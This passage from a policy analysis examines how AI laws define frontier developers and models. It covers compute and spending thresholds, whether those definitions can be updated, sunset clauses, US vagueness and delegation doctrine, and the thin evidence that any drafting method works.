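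Their sample text also relies on a definition of AI. It counts only spending on broadly capable models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Accountants could argue about which projects fit that description, but such disputes would matter less than in most laws because a company that spends $10 billion exceeds the threshold on almost any reading.

Company-based regulation spares more start-ups from unnecessary rules and covers dangers at large developers that model-based laws miss, but it leaves out small developers that are dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies, though this isn't independent support because Ball and Ramakrishnan are co-authors.

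A compromise is to use a company's models to decide whether the law covers it, and then regulate the whole company. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that have started training a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

### Changing the definition later

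ARI proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The Center for Data Innovation also wants definitions of frontier models to change as the technology does. The power to update a definition can correct both kinds of error if it is used.

| Law | Who can change the threshold | Has anyone changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| US computer export controls | Officials, with a six-month delay for some changes | Yes, repeatedly |
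| EU AI Act (10²⁵) | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Not by September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (10²⁶) | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency | No, and the advice starts only in 2027 |

The Commission has moved faster when it didn't need to change the law. For example, it raised its indicator for general-purpose models while finalising its guidelines.

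A legislature can also let regulators change a law in only one direction. ARI would let regulators add to the kinds of risk that developers must address, but not remove any that Congress had listed. This guards against a regulator who wants to weaken the law, but only Congress could fix any overreach in the original list.

ARI proposes an emergency power to halt a developer's work in response to sudden dangers. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. But the proposal covers only a handful of large developers, so the power would probably not help with a danger from a small one.

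A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which limits how long a bad definition can last. ARI would end its scheme after nine years. The deadline can also push legislators to accept a bad definition, as in 2024, when the Senate accepted the wide definition of a communications provider to keep Section 702 from expiring. When Section 702 did lapse in 2026, Congress lost the parts it wanted to keep along with the faulty definition. A review clause that forces a vote on the definition alone would avoid that loss, though legislators could still vote to leave the definition unchanged.

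### Rulings in advance and time to comply

An agency can reduce the harm from an unclear definition by telling people in advance whether the definition covers them. An exporter who thinks a part shouldn't count as "specially designed" can ask the government to rule that it doesn't, but the departments of Commerce, Defense and State must all agree. This helps companies that have the time and money to ask.

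San Francisco's 2019 amendment lets the City Administrator issue standards for applying the surveillance ordinance after a public hearing. Under the text the Board of Supervisors approved, a standard lapses as soon as a supervisor introduces an ordinance that names it and covers the same subject, even if that ordinance never passes. This keeps the elected board in control, but a department could suddenly lose a standard it relies on.

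Guidance can also make a law too narrow. The bureau's 2009 advice that renting out computing power was not an export left a gap in the chip rules until November 2026.

A cure period gives violators time to comply before anyone can sue. San Francisco's departments, for example, get 30 days. This reduces the harm that an overly broad law does to people who break it by accident, although the law still covers the same conduct. It also helps deliberate violators, who can wait until someone complains before they correct the violation.

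### How vague can an American law be?

The US Constitution limits how far legislators can rely on broad wording and later guidance. Courts strike down laws that are so vague that ordinary people have to guess what they forbid, or that officials can enforce them however they like. Courts are strictest with criminal laws and laws that affect speech.

In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village rule that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that a business can read the law and ask officials about it before selling anything, and that the penalty was only a fine. The export rule for data-centre chips also uses the words "designed or marketed".

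In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), by contrast, the Court held that a provision of a federal law was too vague. The provision gave longer prison sentences to people whose earlier crimes posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to estimate that risk by imagining the ordinary version of each crime, instead of looking at what the person had done. A criminal law about models that pose "serious risk" might fail for the same reason if judges had to imagine how people would typically use a model. A law about what someone actually did with a model would be less open to this challenge.

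*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) advises Congress to specify when a developer is entitled to a licence, because courts might otherwise find the licensing procedure unfair. This was already a practical concern in August 2026, when ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

### Who may fill in the details?

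Agencies have also lost some of their freedom to interpret unclear definitions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a doctrine under which judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

In an example from LawAI, the Department of Energy decided in 2010 that a law about "small electric motors" covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. A court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would choose between the two readings itself, and the department might lose. An agency that had to decide what makes a model "frontier" would run the same risk.

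Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term and keep the definition up to date, as LawAI explains. Cavello and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that legislators can no longer leave such definitions to agencies. However, agencies now take a greater risk when they assume a power that the law only implies.

Congress also has to decide how much power to give the agency. If the agency may change only the number of operations, it can't switch to another measure when compute stops working as one. SB 1047 had this fault, because the regulator could have raised or lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost test. If the power is very broad, opponents can argue that Congress has handed over its power to make laws. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025.

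Under another doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that no American agency yet has the authority to license AI models. The EU's treaties let legislators delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law, so the Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold but can't add a new ban to the AI Act by itself.

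Even an agency with clear authority may be slow to update a threshold. According to LawAI, publishing a proposal, collecting comments and issuing a final rule takes from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Congress could exempt threshold updates from these steps. That would speed up corrections, but the public would lose the chance to point out mistakes, and public comments exposed the faults in the 2015 proposal on hacking tools.

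### What evidence is there that these methods work?

There is little evidence that any drafting method reduces both kinds of error, and much of it comes from single cases. San Francisco's exception let city workers keep their phones, but that is one city and one product. A researcher who had helped negotiate the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions was pleased with them, but that isn't a measure of how much research they made possible. The bureau expected that its definition of "specially designed" might cover more items than before, so nobody can conclude that the definition reduced overreach without counting the parts it covers.

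The 2023 chip formula is easier to judge because anyone can check a chip's specifications against the old and new rules. The new formula covered the A800, which the old rule did not, but it failed to cover the H20 and also restricted a gaming card. Company-based regulation has a long record in banking but almost none in AI. SB 53, which is only partly company-based, has been in force for 11 months.

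The cases are also a biased sample because journalists and lawyers write more about definitions that fail than about ones that work. A method that appears mostly in failed laws may therefore just be common.

Agencies could easily get a rough count of needless restrictions by recording how many licence applications they approve without conditions. GAO did something similar for computer exports in the late 1990s. This method misses underreach, because sellers don't need a licence for products the law doesn't cover.
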